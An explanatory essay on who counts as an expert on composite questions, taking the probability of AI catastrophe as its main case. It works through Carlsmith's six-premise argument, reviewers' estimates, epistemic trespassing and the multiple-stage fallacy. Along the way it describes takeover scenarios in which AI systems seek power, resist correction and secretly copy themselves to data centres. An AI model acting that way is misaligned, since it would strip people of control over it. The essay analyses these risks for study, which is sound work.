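# Expertise on questions that span many domains, such as the probability of AI catastrophe

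## Expertise, domains and questions that span several

An expert is someone whose answers to certain questions deserve more trust than most people's, because they know more of the evidence and are better at interpreting it. Those questions usually belong to one subject, as a cardiologist's questions about the heart do, but the probability of AI catastrophe spans several. AI catastrophe means that artificial intelligence causes human extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Its probability depends on what engineers can build, what companies will pay for, how governments react when something goes wrong, and who would win a conflict between people and machines. Less obviously, it also depends on ethics. Many people have stated a probability, with figures ranging from almost zero to almost 100%. It is unclear whether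 any of them is an expert on the whole question or only on part of it.

### Evidence, skills and domains

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019), a paper in the philosophy of knowledge, defines a domain (which it calls a "field") as a set of questions, together with the evidence and skills needed to answer them reliably. A domain can be much smaller than an academic discipline, and its boundaries can be unclear. For example, biochemists and molecular biologists study some of the same questions with different tools.

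Expertise is relative to a domain at a particular time. An expert needs enough of the domain's evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to evaluate that evidence well. Someone who owns every recording of an earthquake but can't read a seismogram lacks the skill, and a seismologist who hasn't yet seen the recordings lacks the evidence.

Trusting an expert can give people a correct answer, but it doesn't make them experts, because they aren't answering from their own evidence and skills. An expert may have no firm answer to a question, because part of knowing a domain is knowing which of its questions are open. Experts can also be wrong. Ballantyne counts Newton as an expert on the physics of his day despite his mistakes. He also distinguishes this kind of competence from social standing. When people call someone an expert on a vast discipline, they are normally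 reporting a reputation, and this is often the case with the label "AI expert".

A composite question, which Ballantyne calls "hybridized", is one whose answer needs evidence from two or more domains, skills from two or more domains to evaluate the evidence, or both. His example is the cause of the Cretaceous-Paleogene extinction, which ended the age of the dinosaurs about 66 million years ago. Palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on it. A palaeontologist can say when species vanish from the fossil record, but it takes a climatologist to say how a cloud of dust affects global temperature, and an explanation of the extinction has to get both right.

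The fields of the people currently working on a question are a poor guide to which domains it needs. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers studied free will mostly by analysing concepts and testing them with thought experiments. Then neuroscientists and psychologists produced experiments that seemed to bear on it, and philosophers who had worked only within philosophy found they lacked evidence.

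Ballantyne thinks that experts in this position should usually become less confident, unless they learn the other domain. He also allows them to give a more modest, conditional answer. For example, an economist can say that companies will buy a certain machine if engineers manage to build it, without judging whether they will. She is then a specialist, someone with expertise on one or a few of the subquestions that make up a composite question. One of the best-known arguments about AI catastrophe consists entirely of conditional claims like this.

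### Six premises about power-seeking AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the worry that people will build AI systems with the wrong objectives and then lose control of them. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any objective, so a capable system might try to get them and resist anyone who tried to take them back. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how seriously to take the risk.

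He calls the systems he has in mind APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model represents fairly accurately what gaining and keeping power would achieve. The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he gives each a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one thing given that another is true. The 80% for incentives, for example, applies only to futures in which APS systems are feasible.

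| Premise | In plain words | Probability, if all earlier rows hold | Product so far | Specialists who could speak to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Machine-learning researchers, chip engineers |
| Incentives | There are strong reasons to build and use them | 80% | 52% | Economists, AI engineers |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to use anyway | 40% | 21% | Researchers on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the intended goals) |
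| High-impact failures | Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% | Safety engineers, lawyers, political scientists |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Security analysts, historians, political scientists |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Moral philosophers, philosophers of mind |

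Each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true, so he can multiply them: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 is about 0.05, or 5%. This is his original probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. "Existential catastrophe" means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which in this argument happens through a permanent loss of human control, with or without extinction.

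Carlsmith is unsure of the number. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. Multiplying his low and high guesses for each premise gave a range from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, without new figures for the separate premises. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology destroys the entire future of the human species. That claim is broader and has no 2070 deadline or list of premises, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

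The right-hand column of the table is a simplification. Alignment difficulty isn't only an engineering question, because the premise compares well-behaved systems with ones that are tempting to deploy, and what tempts a company depends on liability, regulation, competition and how much its managers understand. Carlsmith cites several of these factors in explaining his 40%. Philosophy is relevant too. The instrumental convergence thesis is roughly the idea that agents with very different goals will all tend to want power. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of its leading defences establishes a version strong enough for the argument from power-seeking. A machine-learning researcher would need more than knowledge of how models are trained to answer him.

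Estimating the probability of disempowerment requires yet another kind of evidence. For a trillion dollars of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas) to escalate to the permanent defeat of humanity, people would have to fail repeatedly to correct the problem. Carlsmith uses history to judge whether they would, citing the retreat from nuclear power after accidents, the fact that nuclear weapons spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and the general avoidance of human cloning. So even after the original question is split into six, several of the subquestions still span more than one profession.

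The catastrophe premise is partly ethical. If machines took over and created a good future, perhaps one full of conscious and happy minds, the loss of human power would be much less bad than it seems. Some people expect such a future because they think intelligent beings tend to converge on the right goals. Carlsmith doubts this, and adds that sharing power with AI might someday be right if people choose it knowingly. The premise also raises factual questions, such as what goals the machines would have, but even complete knowledge of their behaviour wouldn't settle how good the result was. Carlsmith gives the premise a 95% probability and says he hasn't thought about it very much.

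He bases the report's timelines figure on his own forecast, investigations by colleagues and expert opinion. He doesn't argue for it in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own number. By the two conditions above, he is relying at least partly on testimony. There was no robust expert consensus for him to adopt on when transformative AI will arrive, and Karnofsky discusses why in *AI Timelines*.

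### Candidates for expertise on the whole

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google and warned about where the technology was heading. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *Second-guess AI 'experts'*, answered that Hinton was the wrong kind of expert. He announced the column on his blog under the title *Who are the real AI experts?*

Cowen begins with COVID-19, when public-health officials had the dominant voice in decisions with enormous economic costs, though they had been trained to put safety first. He fears the same mistake with AI. Judging its wider effects means weighing benefits against harms and modelling how multiple AI systems might keep each other in check, as human institutions do. This takes both social science and computer science, and he says it isn't obvious who could combine the two. He does mention national security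 specialists, who deal with serious dangers all the time, and says he hasn't seen large numbers of them resign to sound the alarm.

That observation is weak evidence. Officials who had never studied the matter would also stay in their jobs, and so might officials who were worried and wanted to help. The column also treats the probability of catastrophe and whether AI development is worth its risks as the same question. Economists are well placed to weigh costs and benefits, but they would need to know the probability, among other things, to do so. Still, the negative half of his case holds up well against the six premises. Knowing how neural networks work helps a lot in judging timelines and alignment difficulty, but rather little in judging disempowerment. Economists have gaps in their knowledge too, and alignment difficulty is an obvious one.

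Cowen concedes something close to this. He thinks the debate is mostly about priors, the background beliefs people hold before they look at the particular evidence, and that the question of who is expert on priors "isn't quite answerable". He then declares his own, some of which affect how likely particular premises are, but in different directions, so someone still has to weigh them against each other. If decentralized societies are robust and intelligence matters less than people think, disempowerment is less likely. If national rivalries will always exist, governments have more reason to build powerful systems and to use them too early, which makes the premises about incentives and high-impact failures more likely to be true.

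AI researchers are still usually treated as the experts on AI catastrophe. After Hinton and others signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023, the UN Secretary-General told the world to take the warnings of "scientists and experts" seriously. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that he glossed over deep divisions among experts. They think disputes about whether AI will transform society rest largely on non-technical assumptions about history and the path of technological change, so they want a wider notion of expertise. They also cite Hinton, who has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and called himself "mildly depressed".

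Prominent people's estimates don't suggest a common body of knowledge either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists probabilities of "doom" from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists, although "doom" in such lists can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or something vaguer. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the disagreement by saying that the technical field is immature. That may well be part of the reason, but if the question is composite, a mature science of AI would narrow the disagreement only on the premises it covers.

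Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine-learning training or experience. Only 2% had little or no familiarity with logistic regression, a basic statistical method, but 63% had never heard of the safety concept of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Safety researchers were more familiar with safety concepts and slightly less familiar with machine learning. This comparison is rough because respondents rated their own familiarity, about one in ten of the people contacted replied, and only around ten respondents were safety researchers. Field also found that the respondents least familiar with safety concepts were the least worried, which may be because reading about the risks causes worry or because worried people read more about them.

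Carlsmith is another candidate, the integrator, who combines specialists' answers into an answer to the whole question. Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith* says he has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford. His claim to be heard rests less on credentials than on showing his reasoning. His team at Open Philanthropy wanted even readers who distrusted its staff to be able to follow the reasoning and point out where it went wrong. This makes errors easier to find, but someone still has to look for them. He warns that most people he discusses the subject with already worry about it, and that this probably affects his judgment in ways he can't fully correct.

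Superforecasters are people whose measured forecasts have proved unusually accurate on short-range questions across many subjects. The case for relying on them is that weighing mixed evidence is a general skill. But they may lack much of the evidence in any given domain, and nobody has a record of forecasting events decades away. A panel of superforecasters later worked through the same six premises and arrived at a total probability of about 1%.

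It might also be possible to train people for the whole question. If a domain is just a set of questions with its evidence and skills, the definition allows researchers to found a discipline around the composite question and teach students the relevant parts of computer science, politics and ethics together. Existential risk studies is an attempt to do this.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, in which participants saw each other's reasons and could revise their ratings. The researchers chose this method so that experts could learn from each other's reasoning and so that disagreements caused only by misunderstood definitions would drop out. For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 at 10% or more if current practices continue.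 "Catastrophic" here means roughly a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than extinction or a permanent loss of control. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what the experts believe and do not claim that they are calibrated to real-world frequencies.

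## What makes a domain, and whether AI catastrophe is one

Experts are experts in a domain, but the boundaries between domains aren't obvious. People draw them in at least four ways: by a set of questions, by shared evidence and skills, by social recognition (degrees, journals and jobs), and by feedback (whether practitioners can find out when they were wrong). All four give roughly the same boundary for cardiology, but not for AI catastrophe.

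### Four ways to draw the boundary

The easiest test for a domain to pass is having a question to answer. Ballantyne lets a field be extremely narrow, so "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" could be a field by itself. So could "What did Cleopatra dream about on her last night?", though nobody will ever be an expert on that. Since every question passes this test, it can't show whether a domain has any experts, which is why the evidence and skills matter.

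A question that spans several fields can still belong to a domain with real experts. Watson (2022) points out in *Epistemic neighbors* that domains overlap and sit inside one another. Haematology-oncology is a fairly recent branch of medicine that overlaps with both the study of blood and the study of cancer. Doctoral students in the philosophy of physics must take a standard series of graduate physics courses, so they learn the evidence and skills of both disciplines together.

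AI catastrophe is not yet a domain of its own. Judging how hard alignment is requires knowing how trained models behave, while judging the risk of human disempowerment requires knowing political history, and few people have studied both. Field's survey suggested that even machine learning and AI safety are partly separate.

Specialists in different fields may even disagree about what a good argument looks like. The philosopher Elijah Millgram notes in *Are you Serious?* (2018) that an argument philosophers find elegant can seem circuitous and fragile to historians, while a case historians find decisive can look to philosophers like piles of evidence. Carlsmith's chain of premises is a philosopher's argument. A historian might have preferred to collect cases in which people lost control of something powerful.

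Reading across disciplines only partly helps. *Forensic Anthropology as a Discipline* quotes the sociologists Collins and Evans, who warn that people who read a scientific literature without contact with the researchers can get a false impression of what it contains and how certain it is. This could happen to anyone who knows AI training mainly from published papers.

AI catastrophe better meets the criterion of social recognition, since some people have paid posts studying it and existential risk studies treats it as one of its subjects. But recognition is weak evidence of reliability. Douglas (2018), in *Resisting the great endarkenment*, notes that institutions have validated whole fields that turned out not to deserve trust. Nguyen, in *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, gives the experts selected and licensed by Scientology as an example of a field gone wrong.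 Their licences show that other Scientologists approve of them. People recognised for expertise in one subject can also be treated as authorities on another, as when a professor of computer science is trusted on how governments would handle an emergency.

Feedback is the hardest test. Douglas places experts on a spectrum according to how easily outsiders can check their success. Anyone can see whether a chess master wins, and a dentist's patients soon know whether the tooth still hurts. At the other end are climate scientists, epidemiologists and toxicologists, who study complicated systems in which the results of an intervention may take a long time to show. Even the effects of past events can be hard to check. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy 2024) describes an unresolved conflict over how the 2008 recession affected mortality. One estimate is more than 250,000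 extra cancer-related deaths in OECD countries, but there is also evidence that total mortality tends to fall during recessions.

AI catastrophe is further along the spectrum than any of these. Extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts, and a permanent loss of control can happen only once. If neither happens, we still learn little about who was right. Suppose one person puts the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 1% and another puts it at 10%. They therefore gave 99% and 90% chances to there being no catastrophe. If none has happened by 2070, more than forty years from now, someone who began with equal trust in the two figures should favour the first by only about 52% to 48%.

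Some parts of the question do get feedback. A forecast about what next year's models can do can be checked next year, and ordinary users can tell when a chatbot breaks down. Nguyen explains how trust can spread from cases like this through what the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls indirect calibration. Nuclear engineering has visible successes and depends on theoretical physics, so outsiders have some reason to trust the physicists too. Millgram adds that outsiders rarely know which parts of physics the engineers use, and those parts may not include string theory. Similarly, a working chatbot is good evidence that its makers know how to train models, but much weaker evidence for their theories about what goals a far more capable system would have. And no working device depends on a correct estimate of whether humanity would recover control from power-seeking machines.

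Douglas thinks that where success is hard to check, experts should have to explain their judgments to non-experts. Carlsmith does this at length. Millgram doubts that such explanations are enough, at least for philosophy. When he gives a class of bright students a philosophical argument and asks for objections, they keep producing them until he moves on, and it takes a lot of experience to tell which ones matter. A reader could likewise understand all six of Carlsmith's premises and still struggle to tell which objections to them matter.

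### Ballantyne's argument about trespassing

No established body of evidence and skills covers the whole question of AI catastrophe, so nearly everyone who answers it works partly outside their own domain. Ballantyne calls this epistemic trespassing, in which an expert in one field passes judgment in another where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes, who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When researchers tested these claims and didn't find the effects, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

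Ballantyne's principle covers less flagrant cases too. If experts accept a claim and recognise that they lack another field's evidence about it, or the skills to evaluate that evidence, they have a reason to become less confident, unless they have a good defence. He distinguishes three kinds of trespass:

- **Neither evidence nor skills.** A neural-network researcher predicts how governments would respond to a disaster, without having studied any.
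- **Skills without evidence.** A statistician could evaluate an AI company's internal safety tests but hasn't seen the results.
- **Evidence without skills.** An economist has read the published experiments on alignment but can't tell a serious result from a quirk of the setup.

Missing evidence isn't always a problem. Ballantyne imagines a mechanic who knows two reliable tests for an engine fault, one taking five minutes and the other several hours. If the quick test finds nothing, the mechanic can reasonably skip the long one. But trespassers know that the question calls for resources from both fields, so they have reason to doubt that their own are enough.

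The principle needs some adjustment for probabilities. Ballantyne writes about people who accept a claim, such as that humans lack free will, whereas someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 5% hasn't accepted or rejected it. For such estimates, becoming less confident more plausibly means giving a wider range and being readier to change it when someone from the missing domain objects. It can't mean moving every estimate towards zero, because "almost certainly not" is also a confident answer. By this standard, Carlsmith's wide range looks better than a single figure close to 0% or 100%. Ballantyne sets aside the question of how much less confident a trespasser should become.

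Ballantyne considers three defences. The first is that the other field has no relevant evidence or skills. This works against astrology. It would also help someone who could show that moral philosophy is irrelevant to AI catastrophe, or that AI safety research is pseudoscience. But believing that a field is worthless is much easier than recognising one that is, and people who haven't studied a field are badly placed to judge it. Ballantyne says he has lost count of the philosophers outside his subfield who have dismissed one of its famous problems as "a complete waste of time".

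A trespasser might instead claim that their own evidence is conclusive. Ballantyne replies that they then have to explain why the discussion continues. This is awkward for LeCun and Yampolskiy, who share a discipline but are at opposite ends of the range of estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe.

The most common defence of trespassing is probably that skills transfer. A physicist may think that philosophy requires only critical thinking, or a forecaster may think that weighing evidence is the same skill everywhere. Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, answer that skills are less likely to transfer the further people get from their own field. Trespassers also usually lack a track record in the new field. Ballantyne compares them to a classical pianist who claims to play bebop without having studied jazz, a claim nobody should believe before hearing the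 pianist play. Even if their skills do transfer, trespassers still have to learn the new field's evidence.

In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit. But a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, which includes taking other people's opinions and the shape of the existing debate very seriously. An outsider with good judgment could still badly misjudge the probability of AI catastrophe by reading the wrong people.

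Ballantyne suggests that people without a defence answer only a narrower or conditional question. This works only if the question can be divided to match people's expertise, and often it can't. In his example, a metaphysician stops asking whether humans are free and asks only whether freedom is compatible with determinism. But experiments on people's intuitions and debates about the laws of nature are relevant to that question too. Several of Carlsmith's premises also span more than one field.

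A conditional claim also avoids trespassing better than a disclaimer does. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that witnesses in court still trespass if they merely add that they aren't speaking as experts. But if every specialist made only conditional claims, nobody would answer the whole question.

Ballantyne accepts this only up to a point. "I suspect we must trespass to answer most important questions," he writes, and he suggests doing it with colleagues from the other field. If a colleague tests an answer and finds it sound, the answer becomes more reasonable. He calls this an easement, after the legal right to cross someone else's land. He admits that a non-expert may not know whether the colleague is representative of the field. This could decide the result for AI catastrophe, because an economist would hear something very different from LeCun than from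 Yampolskiy.

### If everyone trespasses

Read strictly, the principle entitles almost nobody to a confident view about AI catastrophe, including the view that it won't happen. Accusing someone of trespassing also becomes less useful, because if every candidate expert lacks some of the necessary evidence, pointing this out about one of them doesn't help anyone choose between them.

It might help to treat competence as a matter of degree. Watson argues that experts have authority in a neighbouring domain to the extent that competence in their own gives them competence there. In his example, a blood specialist in charge of a patient's care rejects a cancer specialist's advice to do a bone-marrow transplant, because the patient can't get the nutrition that a transplant requires. She doesn't claim to know more about cancer, but she understands the advice well enough to judge it and knows more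 than the cancer specialist about the patient as a whole. Watson also cites studies in which team-based practice reduced medical error by around 20%.

An integrator of views on AI catastrophe would do something similar, but under much less favourable conditions. The two doctors share a basic knowledge of medicine, and they will find out how the patient does. Machine learning and the history of political collapse overlap very little, so competence in one gives little authority in the other.

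In *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, DiPaolo (2021) thinks Ballantyne misidentifies what is wrong with trespassing. For DiPaolo, an adequate account should explain what is wrong even when trespassers don't realise they are trespassing, and the explanation should depend on their being experts. Ballantyne's principle has trouble meeting both requirements. It applies only to people who recognise what they lack, and a complete novice who recognised the same gap would have the same reason for doubt. DiPaolo argues instead that trespassers abuse their authority and neglect the vulnerability of novices, who can't easily tell where an expert's competence ends.

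On DiPaolo's account, a famous AI researcher who gives a single probability of catastrophe on television, knowing that viewers will trust it because of the researcher's technical work, does something worse than an unknown blogger who gives the same figure on the same evidence. The researcher would do less wrong by saying which parts of the estimate come from their own domain. That wouldn't make the figure more accurate, so the account is more useful for deciding what to say than what to believe.

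Marking those parts is also hard. In *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, one interviewee was troubled by people who "fluidly move across boundaries" without declaring where their expertise lies. But the interviewees found it hard to define expertise in practice. Some thought that scientific training let them speak about neighbouring fields with more authority than a layperson.

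Other philosophers defend trespassing itself. Pavličić, Dimitrijević and colleagues (2023), in *Friend or Foe?*, argue that some important scientific discoveries needed outsiders who changed the approach to a problem. They add that a strictly negative view of trespassing would call into question the methods of interdisciplinary fields, which rely on experts from several subjects. Watson gives the smaller example of InnoCentive, set up by the drug company Eli Lilly, which posted 21 problems online that the company's chemists couldn't solve. Outsiders, including a lawyer, solved just over a third of them.

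These examples show that outsiders are good at suggesting ideas. Chemists can test a lawyer's solution and discard it if it fails, so letting outsiders try does little harm. An outsider's new scenario for AI catastrophe, or a flaw they notice in someone's reasoning, is similarly valuable because specialists can examine it. An outsider's overall probability of catastrophe is harder to defend this way because nobody can test it.

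It may matter that the question is new. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that outside experts had very different responsibilities towards the coronavirus than towards other scientific questions, and that conduct that would be irresponsible when discussing vaccination might be obligatory when discussing the new virus. AI catastrophe seems more like the new virus in this respect. Telling outsiders to defer is good advice when a question has a settled body of experts, which this one lacks.

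In his Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith asks who decides who owns a field. Ballantyne treats the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser on the philosophy of religion. Smith replies that Dawkins had by then spent at least a decade mainly on religion, and doubts that philosophers have a better claim to the subject than clergy or sociologists. He says that, in practice, experts are people whose community accepts them as experts. Sometimes such a community holds a field without the knowledge it claims, which he calls squatting. His examples are string theory and the "freshwater" school of macroeconomics, whose members cited each other's papers and won Nobel prizes although, in his view, their models bore little resemblance to reality.

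Anyone could make this charge about AI catastrophe. A sceptic could accuse safety researchers of treating the question as theirs because they got there first and mostly cite each other. A safety researcher could say the same of computer scientists whose authority comes from building the systems. Levy argues that even deciding whether someone has trespassed takes expertise, because it requires judgments about where domains end and which skills carry over. Cowen made such a judgment when he called Hinton the wrong kind of expert. He may well have been right, but his training in economics doesn't settle whether he was.

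### Specialists who can't assess each other

Millgram thinks there is a more basic problem than disputed boundaries. In his 2015 book *The Great Endarkenment*, which Nguyen summarises, he argues that specialists have become "logical aliens" to one another, with different ideas of what counts as a good argument. An expert in one field therefore can't tell real experts from fake ones in another.

He is especially concerned about arguments that span several fields. A recommendation about shielding for a nuclear reactor might start with premises from particle physics, draw inferences in chemistry and end with a conclusion in engineering. No single person is an expert in every step. Every argument also has defeaters, facts that would undermine it if they turned up, and people are less likely to notice them when the argument runs through fields they don't know.

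In the case for AI catastrophe, an estimate in one field can depend on findings in another. Suppose engineers discover that the systems companies find most profitable do much less long-term planning than Carlsmith assumed. A historian estimating whether people could regain control might have assumed a patient, strategic opponent, and might never hear of the discovery. Her estimate would then be out of date even though nothing had changed in her own field.

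Douglas finds Millgram's picture too stark. She thinks outsiders can learn a field's language well enough to talk with its specialists without being able to do their research, though she admits that even this takes a lot of work. Millgram proposes watching for problems that recur across the fields that use a discipline's results, and tracing them back to their source. This might expose bad work in machine learning, which many other fields use. It would be less useful for checking estimates of AI catastrophe, since few fields rely on them in a way that would reveal a mistake.

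Schliesser (2023), in *The Great Endarkenment and the Cognitive Division of Labor, Part I*, is more hopeful because some general methods, such as game theory and Bayesian reasoning (a way of updating probabilities on new evidence), already cross disciplines. He also applies Millgram's thesis to AI. If it is right, he says, society is more likely to collapse on its own than to be taken over by machines, and highly capable AI systems would have at least as much trouble coordinating as people do. This is an objection to the disempowerment premise, but it needs support from computer science. Different systems might well develop incompatible ways of working, but it is less clear why thousands of copies of the same model would.

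Carlsmith's report gives experts from different fields a shared method. It assigns a probability to every premise, so an engineer can dispute one number and a moral philosopher another, and both can see how their change affects the overall probability. However, they still can't easily check each other's numbers.

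## Combining specialists' answers when the parts depend on each other

Carlsmith chose all six of his conditional probabilities himself, so he knew what he was assuming for each. If six specialists each supplied one, most of their assumptions would concern events outside their own fields, and they could easily assume different things without noticing.

### The chain rule

The chain rule gives the probability that several premises are all true. For three premises, A, B and C:

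P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The probability that all three premises are true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second if the first is true, times the probability of the third if the first two are true. This rule holds for any events. If the premises are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the others, the conditions can be dropped and the separate probabilities multiplied. Premises about AI mostly aren't independent in the way coin tosses are.

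Suppose a political scientist supplies the probability of disempowerment. For the chain rule, she has to estimate how likely governments are to lose control of AI for good, given that companies have built and released APS systems, alignment has turned out to be hard, and the systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. If someone asks her only how likely governments are to lose control of AI, she will consider all the futures she finds plausible, and in many of them the systems are weak or well behaved.

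Part of this condition is evidence about her own subject. Governments that let things get so far probably have weak regulators, so she should expect them to respond worse than governments in general would.

She also needs to know what kind of failure it was, because a trading program that crashed the markets by mistake poses a different problem from a system that secretly copied itself to data centres in several countries. Engineers are better placed to say how likely each is. Suppose they say 70% and 30%, and she puts the chance of disempowerment at 10% after the market crash and 60% after the secret copying. The right figure for the chain is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 25%. If she had pictured only the market crash, she would have written 10%, and nobody could have spotted the mistake from that number alone.

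### A hidden common cause

Premises often depend on each other because a common factor influences all of them. Imagine a catastrophe that requires three failures: a company releases a dangerous system, the regulator misses the problem, and governments don't contain the damage. Each failure has a probability of 80% if institutions are incompetent and 20% if they are competent. Nobody knows which is true, and the two possibilities are equally likely.

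Suppose institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and each of three failures independently has a 20% probability if they are competent and 80% if they are incompetent. Three specialists who each estimate one failure separately will say 50%, and multiplying their answers gives 12.5%. But the probability of all three failures is 0.8³, about 51%, if institutions are incompetent, and 0.2³, less than 1%, if they are competent. The true probability is the average of the two, 26%, about twice the product. With six failures, the true probability is 13% and the product is 1.6%, which is too low by a factor of about eight.

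Each specialist's 50% is the correct answer to the question they heard. The combined estimate is wrong because the second and third specialists haven't taken the earlier failures into account. After one failure, the probability that institutions are incompetent rises from 50% to 80%, which makes a second failure 68% likely. After two failures, that probability rises to 94%, which makes a third failure 76% likely. Multiplying 0.5, 0.68 and 0.76 gives 26% again.

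Dependence between premises can also lower the combined probability. If early experiments showed that alignment was very hard, frightened companies might keep their systems off the market, so the same evidence that raised the probability of one premise would lower the probability of the next.

### What Carlsmith's reviewers did

Open Philanthropy asked people with various backgrounds to review a draft of Carlsmith's report, and twelve of the reviews are public. Four of these reviewers are the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Wallace and Thorstad, and three, Daniel Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares, work on AI safety. The other five are the forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, Leopold Aschenbrenner and two anonymous reviewers, a software engineer on an AI research team and a computer scientist. The form they filled in, *Alignment report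 reviewer questions*, asked for rough probabilities for claims it described as "imprecisely operationalized".

Most reviewers gave a probability for every premise, so the exercise didn't divide the question among specialists. Philosophers estimated when engineers would be able to build APS systems, and a software engineer estimated how likely it was that the loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. The table gives six of the reviewers' answers. The last column shows each reviewer's probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070.

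| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
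| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Thorstad's total is the lowest of the twelve. Soares's is the highest, at more than 77%, nearly four million times Thorstad's. Soares explains his total in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, using a three-premise version of the argument.

Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at a total of 2%, but they disagree about the parts behind it. Wallace thinks APS systems probably won't be possible by 2070, though he would expect serious damage if they were possible, the incentives to build them were strong and alignment proved hard. The engineer thinks they very likely will be possible by then, but that serious damage would be unlikely even if all three conditions held.

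Kokotajlo's overall figure doesn't match the product of the probabilities he gives the premises, which is about 44%. In the discussion under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he says his real view is more pessimistic than this, for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and concluded that he had a 2% chance of winning it. By the time Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, while the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

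Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also works. He thinks multi-stage forecasts like this go wrong in three ways. When people estimate the probability of each stage, they forget to assume that the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

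Soares suspects that Carlsmith's probabilities for each premise drifted towards 50%, as happens when someone tries to sound reasonably uncertain. Three premises at 50% give a total of 12.5%, and six give about 1.6%, whatever the subject is. Carlsmith's total of 5% is between the two. Soares also tested himself, and got 77% with his three-premise version and 69% when he quickly filled in all six premises. He believes the true figure is higher than either.

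Other people's overall estimates are also higher than the product of their estimates for the premises. Garfinkel was surprised that his probabilities for the premises multiplied to only 0.4%, since he would have guessed a couple of percent. The superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1%, but their medians for the separate premises multiply to about 0.2%, as Carlsmith notes in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. That gap is weaker evidence, because the product of the medians can differ from the overall median even when each forecaster's own numbers are consistent.

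Dividing the question seems to lower people's answers, but the lower answers aren't obviously the biased ones. People are also prone to the conjunction fallacy, in which they judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts, and breaking the story up is a standard correction.

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the correct answer, however many steps there are. Yudkowsky's worst example of the fallacy was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that he had estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. He said he had also deliberately left out alternative routes because he thought they were much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy.

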